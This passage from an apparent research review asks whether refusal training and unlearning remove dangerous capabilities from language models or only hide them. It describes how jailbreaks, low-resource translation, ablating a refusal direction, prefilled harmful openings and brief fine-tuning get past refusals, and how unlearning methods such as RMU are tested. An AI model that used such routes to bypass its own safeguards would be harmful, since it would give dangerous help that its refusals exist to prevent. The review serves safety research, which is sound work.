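Refusals held up across the first two tiers and dropped sharply in the third. For plain translations, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the first tier and close to 80% in the fourth. The paper's fourth-tier figures for Aya are inconsistent. The 31% figure for the third tier is five of 16 combinations, from four languages with four versions of each. Models refused about half the time in only a few combinations, which suggests that a refusal needs some internal signal to pass a threshold.

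An unusual form does not always weaken refusals. Qwen refused some altered versions more often than the English ones.

The study counts an answer as a failure if an automatic classifier does not label it a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues excluded answers that were very short, in the wrong language or full of invalid characters, but did not check whether the rest were correct or useful. A small model that writes poor Zulu may fail to refuse and still give no real help. To count a language as part of the gap between refusals and capabilities, a tester would have to show both that refusals fail in it and that the capability works. The three models are also small and noticeably less capable than the leading ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a large commercial model would behave.

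Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations. Given one of each, it picked out the harmful one at least 85% of the time in the first three tiers of languages. So in the third tier, the models often answered requests even though their activations indicated that the requests were harmful, because this signal did not carry through to the activity that drives refusals. The classifier's accuracy fell towards chance only in some languages of the fourth tier.

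Understanding a harmful input does not guarantee that a model will refuse it, which complicates the case for safety-capability parity. A safeguard must understand an input to detect the harm in it, but training must also teach the model to refuse harmful requests in every form it can read.

### Whether refusals can generalise as widely

The best reply to the argument from scale is that a more capable model should also be better at spotting harmful requests. If refusals draw on the model's full understanding, the model will refuse harmful requests in each new kind of input it learns to read. Deliberative alignment tries to achieve this by training a model to reason over written safety policies.

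OpenAI published an example in which its o1 model decoded a disguised request, noticed that the disguise was meant to get round its policies, checked the request against them and refused. It detected the harm using the same skill it would have needed to answer. In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than earlier models at withholding harmful answers and also more willing to answer harmless questions, so it was not simply refusing more. OpenAI also reports that the training generalised strongly to safety scenarios outside the training data. Such scenarios include languages and formats that safety training leaves out.

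If this holds generally, the gap should shrink as models improve, as in the last row of the table of invented figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, agreed that reasoning of this kind should catch most of the attempts he had seen. He also pointed out that OpenAI's tests used inputs designed for models that did not reason about policies. Good results on those inputs don't show how well the method will work once people design inputs with the reasoning in mind.

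Pathmanathan and Huang often got safe answers by asking their small models again, which suggests that some failures are fixable. To make use of this, they had each model write eight answers and kept the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. On average, this cut the rate of unsafe answers by 28% to 35% on three safety tests, but it also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a knowledge test.

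Whether refusal training covers an input is partly a matter of probability. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to some kind of input 10% of the time. A list of the kinds of input the model refuses might include this one, but if each try were independent, someone who asked eight times would have a 57% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Developers can also benefit from this variation by sampling several answers and showing only the safest.

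Pathmanathan and Huang trained their models to imitate the reasoning of larger models, and using a larger teacher model did not reliably make the student model safer. OpenAI trained its models on reasoning from models of the same kind, so its results may be better.

Ordinary refusal training also seems to leave some safety knowledge unused. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* reports that models with such training did much better on unfamiliar inputs when researchers took the best of several answers, and better still as the number of answers grew. The models could already recognise requests they should refuse but did not do so consistently, so this ability was itself latent. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025), which presents the same approach, trained models to use this knowledge by reasoning from guidelines. Their refusals then covered more inputs,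 though they still trailed the best existing methods on some unfamiliar ones.

Other evidence casts doubt on how much the written reasoning contributes. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models of up to about 20 billion weights, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would refuse in its final answer, using only the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where 50% is chance. The first word the model wrote was almost no help in predicting refusal.

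Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same usual outcome with reasoning switched on or off. Where reasoning made a difference, three of the models answered more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the fourth refused more. None of them improved on both kinds of prompt. The models sometimes appeared to reverse their decisions in the written reasoning, but about 74% of these reversals came when repeated sampling showed that the outcome was already nearly fixed.

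Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision is not a fault in itself, because many requests are clear from the start. A quick decision can also cover many kinds of input. But their result weakens the hope that a model initially inclined to answer an unfamiliar input will then reason its way to a refusal. The four models they tested seldom did this, and the existing training methods they tried did not change that. Those methods mostly made the models refuse more often, including when the request was harmless.

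OpenAI's other research has found mixed results on how far trained behaviour spreads beyond its training data. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the areas used for training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a method that feeds the model documents about good or bad behaviour between pretraining and post-training. The documents affected results on tests that resembled them. But good and bad documents led to similar results on ordinary chat, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither kind changed the results compared with leaving the documents out. Both studies look at good behaviour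 in general, of which refusals are one part. They suggest that how far trained behaviour spreads depends heavily on the training method, so it is too early to generalise from either result.

Other researchers have studied whether the uncovered inputs have something in common. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) examined models' activations on many types of jailbreak, an input designed to get past refusals. They extracted a pattern of activity from one type and could use it to weaken other types with quite different wording and content. They also found that successful jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal signal that a request was harmful.

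If dissimilar inputs work by the same mechanism, a developer may be able to block them without finding them all. In the invented example, suppose 15 of the 25 uncovered kinds of input depend on weakening the model's detection of harm. One defence that restores this detection could cover all 15, including kinds nobody had discovered, and leave ten uncovered. This is the most direct challenge to the argument's fourth premise, that closing known routes does not show that none remains, because a developer would have far fewer mechanisms to address than inputs.

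Inputs that get past refusal training probably do so through more than one mechanism. Ifebi and colleagues found that some altered versions of a request weakened the model's recognition of harm, as Ball and colleagues would expect. Plain translation into third-tier languages left that recognition largely intact, but it no longer reliably led to refusal. Strengthening recognition of harm might therefore do little against translated requests. Even so, two or three mechanisms would be far easier to defend against than thousands of separate inputs.

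### How much accuracy survives on an unusual route

An uncovered input is dangerous only if the answer is good. A model that has to make sense of an awkward request may have less capacity left for the question itself, and some defenders of refusals count on this. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives the loss a name and a definition:

tax = (ordinary accuracy − accuracy when refusals fail) / ordinary accuracy

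If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when asked plainly and 60% when asked by an unusual route, the tax is 25%, the share of its original accuracy that is lost. A model that refuses plain requests has no ordinary accuracy to compare with, so the researchers started with a model that answered freely and made it refuse subjects with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. They then compared its accuracy by the unusual route with the original model's accuracy when asked plainly. This comparison measures whether the answers are correct, which tests that count only refusals do not.

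*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. It tested Anthropic's models with 28 jailbreaks on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when it used the maximum amount of reasoning. Even with that loss, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak.

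Most of the 28 jailbreaks failed against the filters that Anthropic now runs alongside its models, but the strongest one got past them and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. The averages somewhat favor the attacker, because Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways and kept the best score, to imitate a person who keeps trying. All the models come from one company, so the trend may be less regular in other companies' models.

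The falling tax strengthens the argument from scale. In the invented example, suppose the weaker model loses 33.1% of its accuracy on the uncovered kinds and the stronger one loses 7.7%. The weaker model's 20 uncovered kinds are then equivalent to about 13 at full accuracy, and the stronger model's 30 are equivalent to about 28. The number of uncovered kinds has grown by half, but the capability available through them has roughly doubled, so refusals would have to extend to more kinds quickly to make up for the increase.

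Awkward inputs still reduce performance on some tasks. Averaged over all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that demands the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that relies most on recall. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, which requires a series of steps, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% on average. Awkward inputs may therefore still hinder long and difficult projects, where help from a model could matter most. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a leading model is safe to release.

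## What refusal training changes inside the model

If an unusual prompt gets a model to answer questions it normally refuses, with most of its usual accuracy, refusal training cannot have removed the capability. But that evidence covers only the inputs that testers tried, and it doesn't explain what the training did. Researchers who have the model's weights can test more directly whether the capability remains. They can compare the model before and after training, and look inside it for the information behind the answers it refuses to give.

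### The refusal direction

At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern that the activations can contain to a greater or lesser degree. If *a* is the list of activations and *r* is the direction, scaled to have length 1, the amount is

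a · r = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_d r_d

where *d* is the number of dimensions. Suppose there are only two, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (5, 10) contain 3 + 8 = 11 units of it, while activations of (8, −6) contain 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. Researchers have linked directions like this to many properties of a text, such as its sentiment, topic and language.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so a similarity of 0.5 indicates a real overlap.

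In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on a single direction in the models' activations, and that disabling it leaves their other capabilities nearly intact. This strongly supports the premise that latent capabilities remain after refusal training, because one direction is far too small to hold the content of all the answers a model had been refusing to give. That content must be elsewhere in the model. However, the tests of other capabilities covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rather than dangerous subjects.

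In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two 8-billion-parameter models scored about as well on hazardous-knowledge questions they refuse when asked openly as on ones they answer. If refusal training had reduced this knowledge, the models should have scored lower on the refused questions. The test was multiple-choice, so it shows only that the models could pick out a correct answer, which is easier than writing one. It also compared different questions within each model, rather than the same questions before and after refusal training.

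Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect on behaviour, and noted that it might represent harm or danger instead. They also warned that their findings might not extend to larger models or to the leading commercial ones. Later work has revised their account in several ways.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons. Some requests concerned crime or hate speech, while others asked for something the model could not do or were too vague to answer. The study used three open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. In Google's Gemma 2, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Refusals on safety or policy grounds resembled one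 another more than they resembled refusals of impossible or unclear requests.

The directions differed much less in how they affected the rate of refusal. When the researchers strengthened any one of them, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until in most cases they refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. One produced replies about not being human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced warnings about harm or the law.

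To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one style or subject. The shared core explains the similar effects, but it isn't the whole mechanism. With the safety direction disabled, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were impossible, unclear or based on treating the model as a person.

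These revisions make refusal look more complicated, but no more like a loss of knowledge. In both accounts, the model still processes the request, and refusal is something it does in addition.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal direction is distinct from the model's representation of harm. A model that stops refusing could therefore still recognise harmful requests.

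Researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the standard formatting that follows it. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the second, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The model therefore seemed to represent at the first position whether a request was harmful, and at the second whether to refuse it.

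This alone could not rule out that the model had misjudged some requests by the second point. A further experiment, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the model's judgement of harm from its tendency to refuse by asking it whether a request could cause harm. A judgement of harm would push the answer towards "yes", while a tendency to refuse would push it towards "no". Strengthening the harm direction on a harmless request changed the model's answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, so that direction could make a model decline a request that it still classed as harmless.

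Other groups have since found a similar separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal signals in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traces both signals through the layers of a multilingual model. The harm signal was clearest in the middle layers, which removed much of the information about the request's language. The change in activations that accompanied refusal grew steadily and was largest in late layers, where it was almost at right angles to the harm signal.

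That arrangement could explain the finding by Ifebi and colleagues that models detected harm in many languages but refused reliably in fewer of them. If the middle layers detect harm in much the same way in every language and the late layers produce the refusal, training can fail to connect detection to refusal in languages that are rare in its examples.

The studies disagree about the middle layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports almost no overlap between the harm and refusal directions at any layer, whereas *HARC* (2026) found the two closely aligned at mid-depth in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and furthest apart in the late layers. *HARC* found the same structure in five model families. Both papers found a clear separation by the late layers. They measured refusal differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

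The separation matters for defence because the harm signal seems to last longer than the refusals do. Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful requests had minimal effect on their internal recognition of harm. They used this signal to build a detector, which on one model correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion to get past refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* instead trains a model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together, which its abstract says improves safety without sacrificing general capabilities. Both methods suit hosted models better than downloaded ones, because anyone with the weights can leave the detector off and might separate the signals again by further training.

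### Refusals before refusal training

Refusal training may not have to build much that is new, because base models already refuse some harmful requests. It might therefore disturb less of what was already in the model than if it had to build a refusal mechanism from nothing. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests.

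In two of the three models, Gemma 2 and a small Qwen model, the refusal direction from the chat version also worked in the base version. Training had apparently strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. By the definition used for other capabilities, refusal was partly latent before refusal training elicited it.

The third model, the first version of Llama, refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the chat version's long, moralising ones, and the directions did not transfer as well. Its developers had gathered its web data before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, whereas the newer models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

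Commenters on the study also questioned whether the newer base models were trained on ordinary web text. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material out of its pretraining data, and the data for a later Qwen model included instructions and text generated by earlier models. In reply, one of the researchers tested Pythia, an older model with public training data, and found that it refused 13% of the harmful requests. Refusal can therefore arise without such additions, though they may account for much of the 48%. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers phrase the input to a base model, and Kissane and colleagues advise against giving the exact numbers much weight.

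### Reading refused information with a probe

Directions also offer a way to look for the withheld information itself. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some fact:

ŷ = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

Here ŷ is the prediction and the *a*'s are the activations. The researcher chooses the numbers *b* and the *w*'s to make the predictions as accurate as possible on known examples, without changing the model. If the probe also predicts well on new examples, the activations must contain information related to the fact.

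A probe has to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. There are only about 200 countries, and a model may have several thousand activations at each layer, so a probe with one weight per activation could perfectly fit any list of national statistics, even a random one. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and also penalise large weights.

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used probes on three open chat models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They chose questions that the models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these questions have no reliable answer. The researchers wanted to know what number the model would give, true or not, so they first collected the answers the models gave when they failed to refuse.

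They then recorded the models' activations on a neutral sentence that only named the country or occupation, and used a probe to predict from those activations the number the model would have given. For the average IQ of countries, the predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the models' answers, which means the probe accounted for more than 64% of the variation in those answers. In the largest of the three models, correlations for most of the questions were around 0.7, and a few were above 0.9. Correlations in the smaller models were significantly lower, though many were still around 0.6.

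These numbers are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the best result from any layer. The probes did much worse on some subjects, including political figures and invented names.

To find out where the information came from, Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes to the base models and applied them, without refitting, to the chat versions. On many questions these probes did about as well as the original probes, so training had left some of the information in the same form and place. On other questions they transferred poorly, often where the original probe had also been weak.

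The main objection is that researchers may be able to read information from a model that the model cannot use. For example, the model's activations for a country might reflect its wealth and continent, and a probe could combine these into a good guess at the IQ figure even if the model never did. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that using a simple probe makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

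They tried to meet the objection with a second task. They had the models compare up to 15,000 pairs of items for each kind of item, for instance by asking which of two countries had more income inequality. From the choices they worked out a score *s* for each item, using the standard Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

An item that the model nearly always chooses gets a high score. The researchers compared the rankings from these scores and from the probe's predictions. In the largest model, the rank correlation was above 0.7 for two questions about occupations, which covered the percentage of women and the average IQ in each occupation.

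The agreement makes it more plausible that the model draws on the same information in both tasks, but does not prove it. Wealth and continent could influence the comparisons just as they influence the probe. To show that the model uses the pattern the probe found, researchers would have to alter that pattern and see whether the answers changed, which this study did not do. The models also normally refused to make the comparisons, so the result provides little evidence about whether refused information affects their everyday answers.

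The probes show that refusal training can leave information in the model, but they provide limited evidence about dangerous capabilities. They recovered single numbers, many of them closer to prejudices than to knowledge. A harmful capability usually involves a procedure with many steps that have to fit together, and this study did not test whether a probe could read such a procedure. Retraining the model is a better test of whether it can still use the information.

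### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) combined probes with retraining in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They considered whether fine-tuning might delete an unwanted capability, leave it there and add a small transformation on top (a "wrapper"), or make the model rely on a different capability instead.

Large language models learn too many capabilities from too much data to be easy to test cleanly. The researchers instead trained small models on artificial tasks, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string. Fine-tuning then taught it to count only the letter *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*'s was always one more than the number of *a*'s, so a model could get every answer right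 by counting the *a*'s, which it had already learned to do, and adding one.

When the model had seen few *b*'s in pretraining, it took this shortcut and answered correctly only when the shortcut worked. Its answers suggested that it had replaced one skill with another, but a linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from its activations. Removing 5 to 15 neurons (single units in the network) made the model count *a*'s again, provided that the fine-tuning had changed the weights in small steps, as it usually does in practice. The researchers took those neurons to be the wrapper.

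When the models were retrained on the original task, those whose pretraining had included plenty of *b*'s recovered the old skill within about 100 to 1,000 training steps, while those with few *b*'s took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count *b*'s needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*'s, and its weights had to change more.

When fine-tuning used larger update steps and the data offered no shortcut, it altered the old skill by changing how the model processed the string. The wrapper account describes what usually happens when update steps are small and the model already has a skill it can adapt.

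In the most relevant experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write short English stories with features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, and finally trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model whose pretraining data had contained no stories with twists.

The table shows the percentage of stories that another language model judged to have a twist. The two fine-tuned models are the ones in which fine-tuning had suppressed twists the most.

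| | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned in smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started out writing equally few twists, so a behavioural test would not have distinguished them. The two that had once learned about twists began writing them again sooner than the third model began writing them. The third model lacked only that earlier learning, so the comparison is fair.

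The percentages are rough. Almost all are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. Prediction loss on stories with twists also supports them, since the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* studied a different kind of task, keeping track of people and objects in a text. Models get much better at this when developers fine-tune them on mathematics, and the paper concluded that the fine-tuning had enhanced a mechanism the original model already had. This supports the general idea that fine-tuning adjusts what a model already has, but it is weaker evidence about refusals because the fine-tuning improved an ability rather than suppressing one.

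Neither study involved refusal training or dangerous knowledge, and a plot twist is much simpler to learn than a branch of chemistry. The wrapper account also relies on a weak test of whether a capability has survived. Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a simple linear layer, trained on the model's activations, can produce the right answer, which again treats readable information as a capability. Their retraining results are better evidence because the model itself had to do the task in those experiments.

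### The first few words of a reply

If refusal training adds a wrapper, the wrapper acts mostly on the opening words of a response, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025).

The probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(the rest, given the first token)

Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting a particular harmful answer and a 20% chance of completing it once started, so the probability of the whole answer is 10%. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to 0.01% and changes nothing else, the probability of the whole answer drops to 0.002%. The model now looks safe, but it still has a 20% chance of completing the answer once it starts.

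To see whether real training works like this, the researchers took 330 harmful requests, wrote out a harmful answer to each with the help of another model, and moved through the answers token by token. At each position, they compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of its base model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

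In this formula, *p(v)* and *q(v)* are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to token *v*, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model behaved much like the base model, and its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

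The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% of them with a single phrase. Starting a reply with such a phrase prevents most harmful answers even in base models. The Llama 2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 16.4% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the figure fell from 85.4% to 8.7%. In ordinary text, people who start by declining rarely go on to help, and the base models had learned this in pretraining. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making the model start its replies with a refusal phrase.

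The two usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals start with the refusal, so the examples don't show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it generates itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever starts a harmful answer that training could penalise.

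Qi and colleagues tried to fill this gap with what they called safety recovery examples, each made up of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 of these, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. When given the opening of a harmful answer, the original model continued it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. After the extra training, it did so in 3% to 5%. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed.

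The model also became more resistant, though less evenly, to two other kinds of attack, whose success rates on the same set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not enough.

Safety recovery training makes the suppression reach further into the answer, but a greater difference from the base model late in a reply is not evidence that the model has lost the knowledge behind the answer. The study used models from 2023 and 2024, which answer without reasoning first. Newer models often reason at length before they reply, and training that rewards or corrects this reasoning may affect more of the output. However, in the small reasoning models that Ri and colleagues studied, the activations at the first token of the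 reasoning already predicted most refusals, so the decision to refuse may still come early.

### How further training undoes refusals

Brief further training can remove a model's refusals, sometimes by accident when the training data is harmless. The wrapper account predicts this because it holds that refusal training leaves a capability in place and only adds a small component that stops the model from using it. Further training can then elicit the capability by weakening that component, which takes little information. If refusal training had deleted the capability, further training would have to teach it again.

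The work on opening words shows why the change can be so quick. Training makes its largest adjustments where the model gives the target text a very low probability. A token with a probability of 0.01% has a loss of 9.2 nats, compared with 0.7 nats for a token with a probability of 50%. When a safety-trained model is trained on answers it would normally refuse to give, nearly all of the loss comes from the first few tokens. Refusal training also had its largest effect on these tokens, so the new training most strongly changes the behaviour that kept the model safe.

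Accidental loss of refusals probably has a related cause. Training on helpful replies to harmless requests also teaches the model how to begin a reply, and a general shift towards helpful openings can weaken its refusals. Jain and colleagues add that a new task may need some of the underlying skills that the wrapper restrains, in which case training on the task favours removing the wrapper.

Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by protecting the opening words. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token in the training text counts equally. Their version multiplies the adjustment for the token at position *t* by

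weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^βₜ)

where p_old is the probability that the original safety-trained model gave to the token and p_new is its current probability. At the start of training the two are equal and the weight is 1. As the token becomes more probable than it originally was, the weight shrinks, and training stops pushing it further. The constant βₜ determines how quickly this happens. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is about 0.02 when βₜ is 2 and about 0.89 when it is 0.1. The researchers used high values for the first five tokens and a low value for the rest, which left the model free to learn a new task but not to change how it begins its replies.

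One test used harmless data for summarising conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the protected version kept it at 3.2%. Their summarising scores were similar, at 51.7 and 50.1. Gemma's rate hardly rose under ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so accidental loss of safety depends on the model as well as the task. When the data was designed to undo safety training, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to about 80–90% in both models, while the protected version held it to about 11% or less.

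Protecting a handful of tokens preserved most of the refusals, which supports the explanation. As a safeguard, the method suits companies that sell fine-tuning on their own servers, because they control the training.

Removing refusals does not add to a model's knowledge, so the danger depends on what the model could already do. OpenAI examined this in a worst-case study of its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. Besides removing refusals, the company trained the models to perform as well as they could on biology and cybersecurity tasks. These models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk in both fields.

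The refusals had therefore masked a limited capability, and even a determined attempt to bring it out did not produce a leading model. The limit came from what the gpt-oss models had learned, not from their safety training, so the same method could give a much more worrying result with a more capable model. The study also reflects only what one company could achieve with 2025 training methods.

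## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

After refusal training, a model's weights still contain much of the knowledge needed to give the answers it refuses. Unlearning is meant to remove such knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. If it worked, a developer would not have to find and block every way of eliciting a dangerous capability, because the model would no longer have it.

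An unlearning method is meant to remove knowledge in its forget domain and preserve knowledge in its retain domain. Developers represent each domain with a set of examples. To unlearn dangerous biology, they might use papers on pathogens as the forget set and encyclopedia articles as the retain set.

Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the ideal result is the model the company would have got by retraining without those records. Dangerous knowledge can't be traced to a specific list of records, so the forget set (the data chosen to represent what the model should forget) is only a sample of the subject, and the method has to generalise from it. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this makes success hard to define as well as to measure.

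### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes a capability hard to observe but leaves what produces it in the model. After removal, the model can regain the capability no more easily than a model that never had it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition for single facts. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Imagine a second model, trained in a world where it began in 1949. If unlearning removes this fact from both models, nobody can tell from the weights which model came from which world. In symbols,

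I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the two years are equally likely, it is 1 bit when the weights settle the answer and 0 when they reveal nothing about it. The definition applies only to facts that a model could not work out from its other knowledge.

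The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes an intermediate level, at which a model's internal representation of a subject is weakened but partly recoverable. It classes most methods that adjust the weights against the forget set as suppression, and calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

### Why a low score fits both

The usual test of unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about topics close to the dangerous ones so that publishing the test would not reveal sensitive information. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. That is reasonable for an ordinary model, but after unlearning, a score near 25%, the level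 of guessing, could also mean that the model has the knowledge and can't use it when asked about the subject.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even ideal behaviour cannot establish whether knowledge has been removed or hidden. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two matched almost perfectly, so that the first model's outputs made it appear to have forgotten Korean.

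When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three had behaved alike beforehand, so the difference must have come from what was left in the imitator's weights. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

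### How the main methods work

The simplest method reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It lowers the quantity

loss = −L_forget + L_retain

where each *L* is the usual prediction loss on that set. The model gets worse at predicting text from the forget domain and, if all goes well, stays as good at the rest. Researchers call this gradient difference.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, scrambles the model's activations instead. At a chosen layer, training lowers

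loss = ‖φ(f) − c·u‖² + α ‖φ(r) − φ₀(r)‖²

averaged over many tokens. Here *f* is a token of forget text and *r* a token of retain text, φ gives the activations in the model being trained, and φ₀ gives those in the original. The direction *u* is random and stays fixed, *c* sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term drives the activations for every forget text towards the same meaningless pattern, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were.

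Neither term in RMU's loss refers to the weights that store the knowledge. An early form of RMU, described in *The WMDP Benchmark*, changed the weights of only three layers and pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes do poorly on RMU models even though people have recovered the knowledge by changing the input, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

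Circuit breaking also works on activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that makes a model's activations on harmful material unlike the original ones. Because circuit breaking acts on harmful content as the model produces it, it can disrupt an answer that has already begun, which refusal training often fails to do. The size of the activations also often rose sharply, although the training did not directly control it.

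In each round of latent adversarial training, the software searches for a change to the model's activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. Developers hope this will protect against inputs they have not thought of, since many different inputs may lead to similar activations.

Training against simulated tampering uses an opponent that changes the weights. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model to restore the capability, then adjusts the original so that this fine-tuning would have achieved less. In outline, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

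min_θ max_A capability(A(θ))

where *A* is any attack in the simulated set. Siddiqui and colleagues raise two problems. The computing cost is very high, and the protection is only as good as the simulated opponents, so it may fail against an attack that differs from them in small ways.

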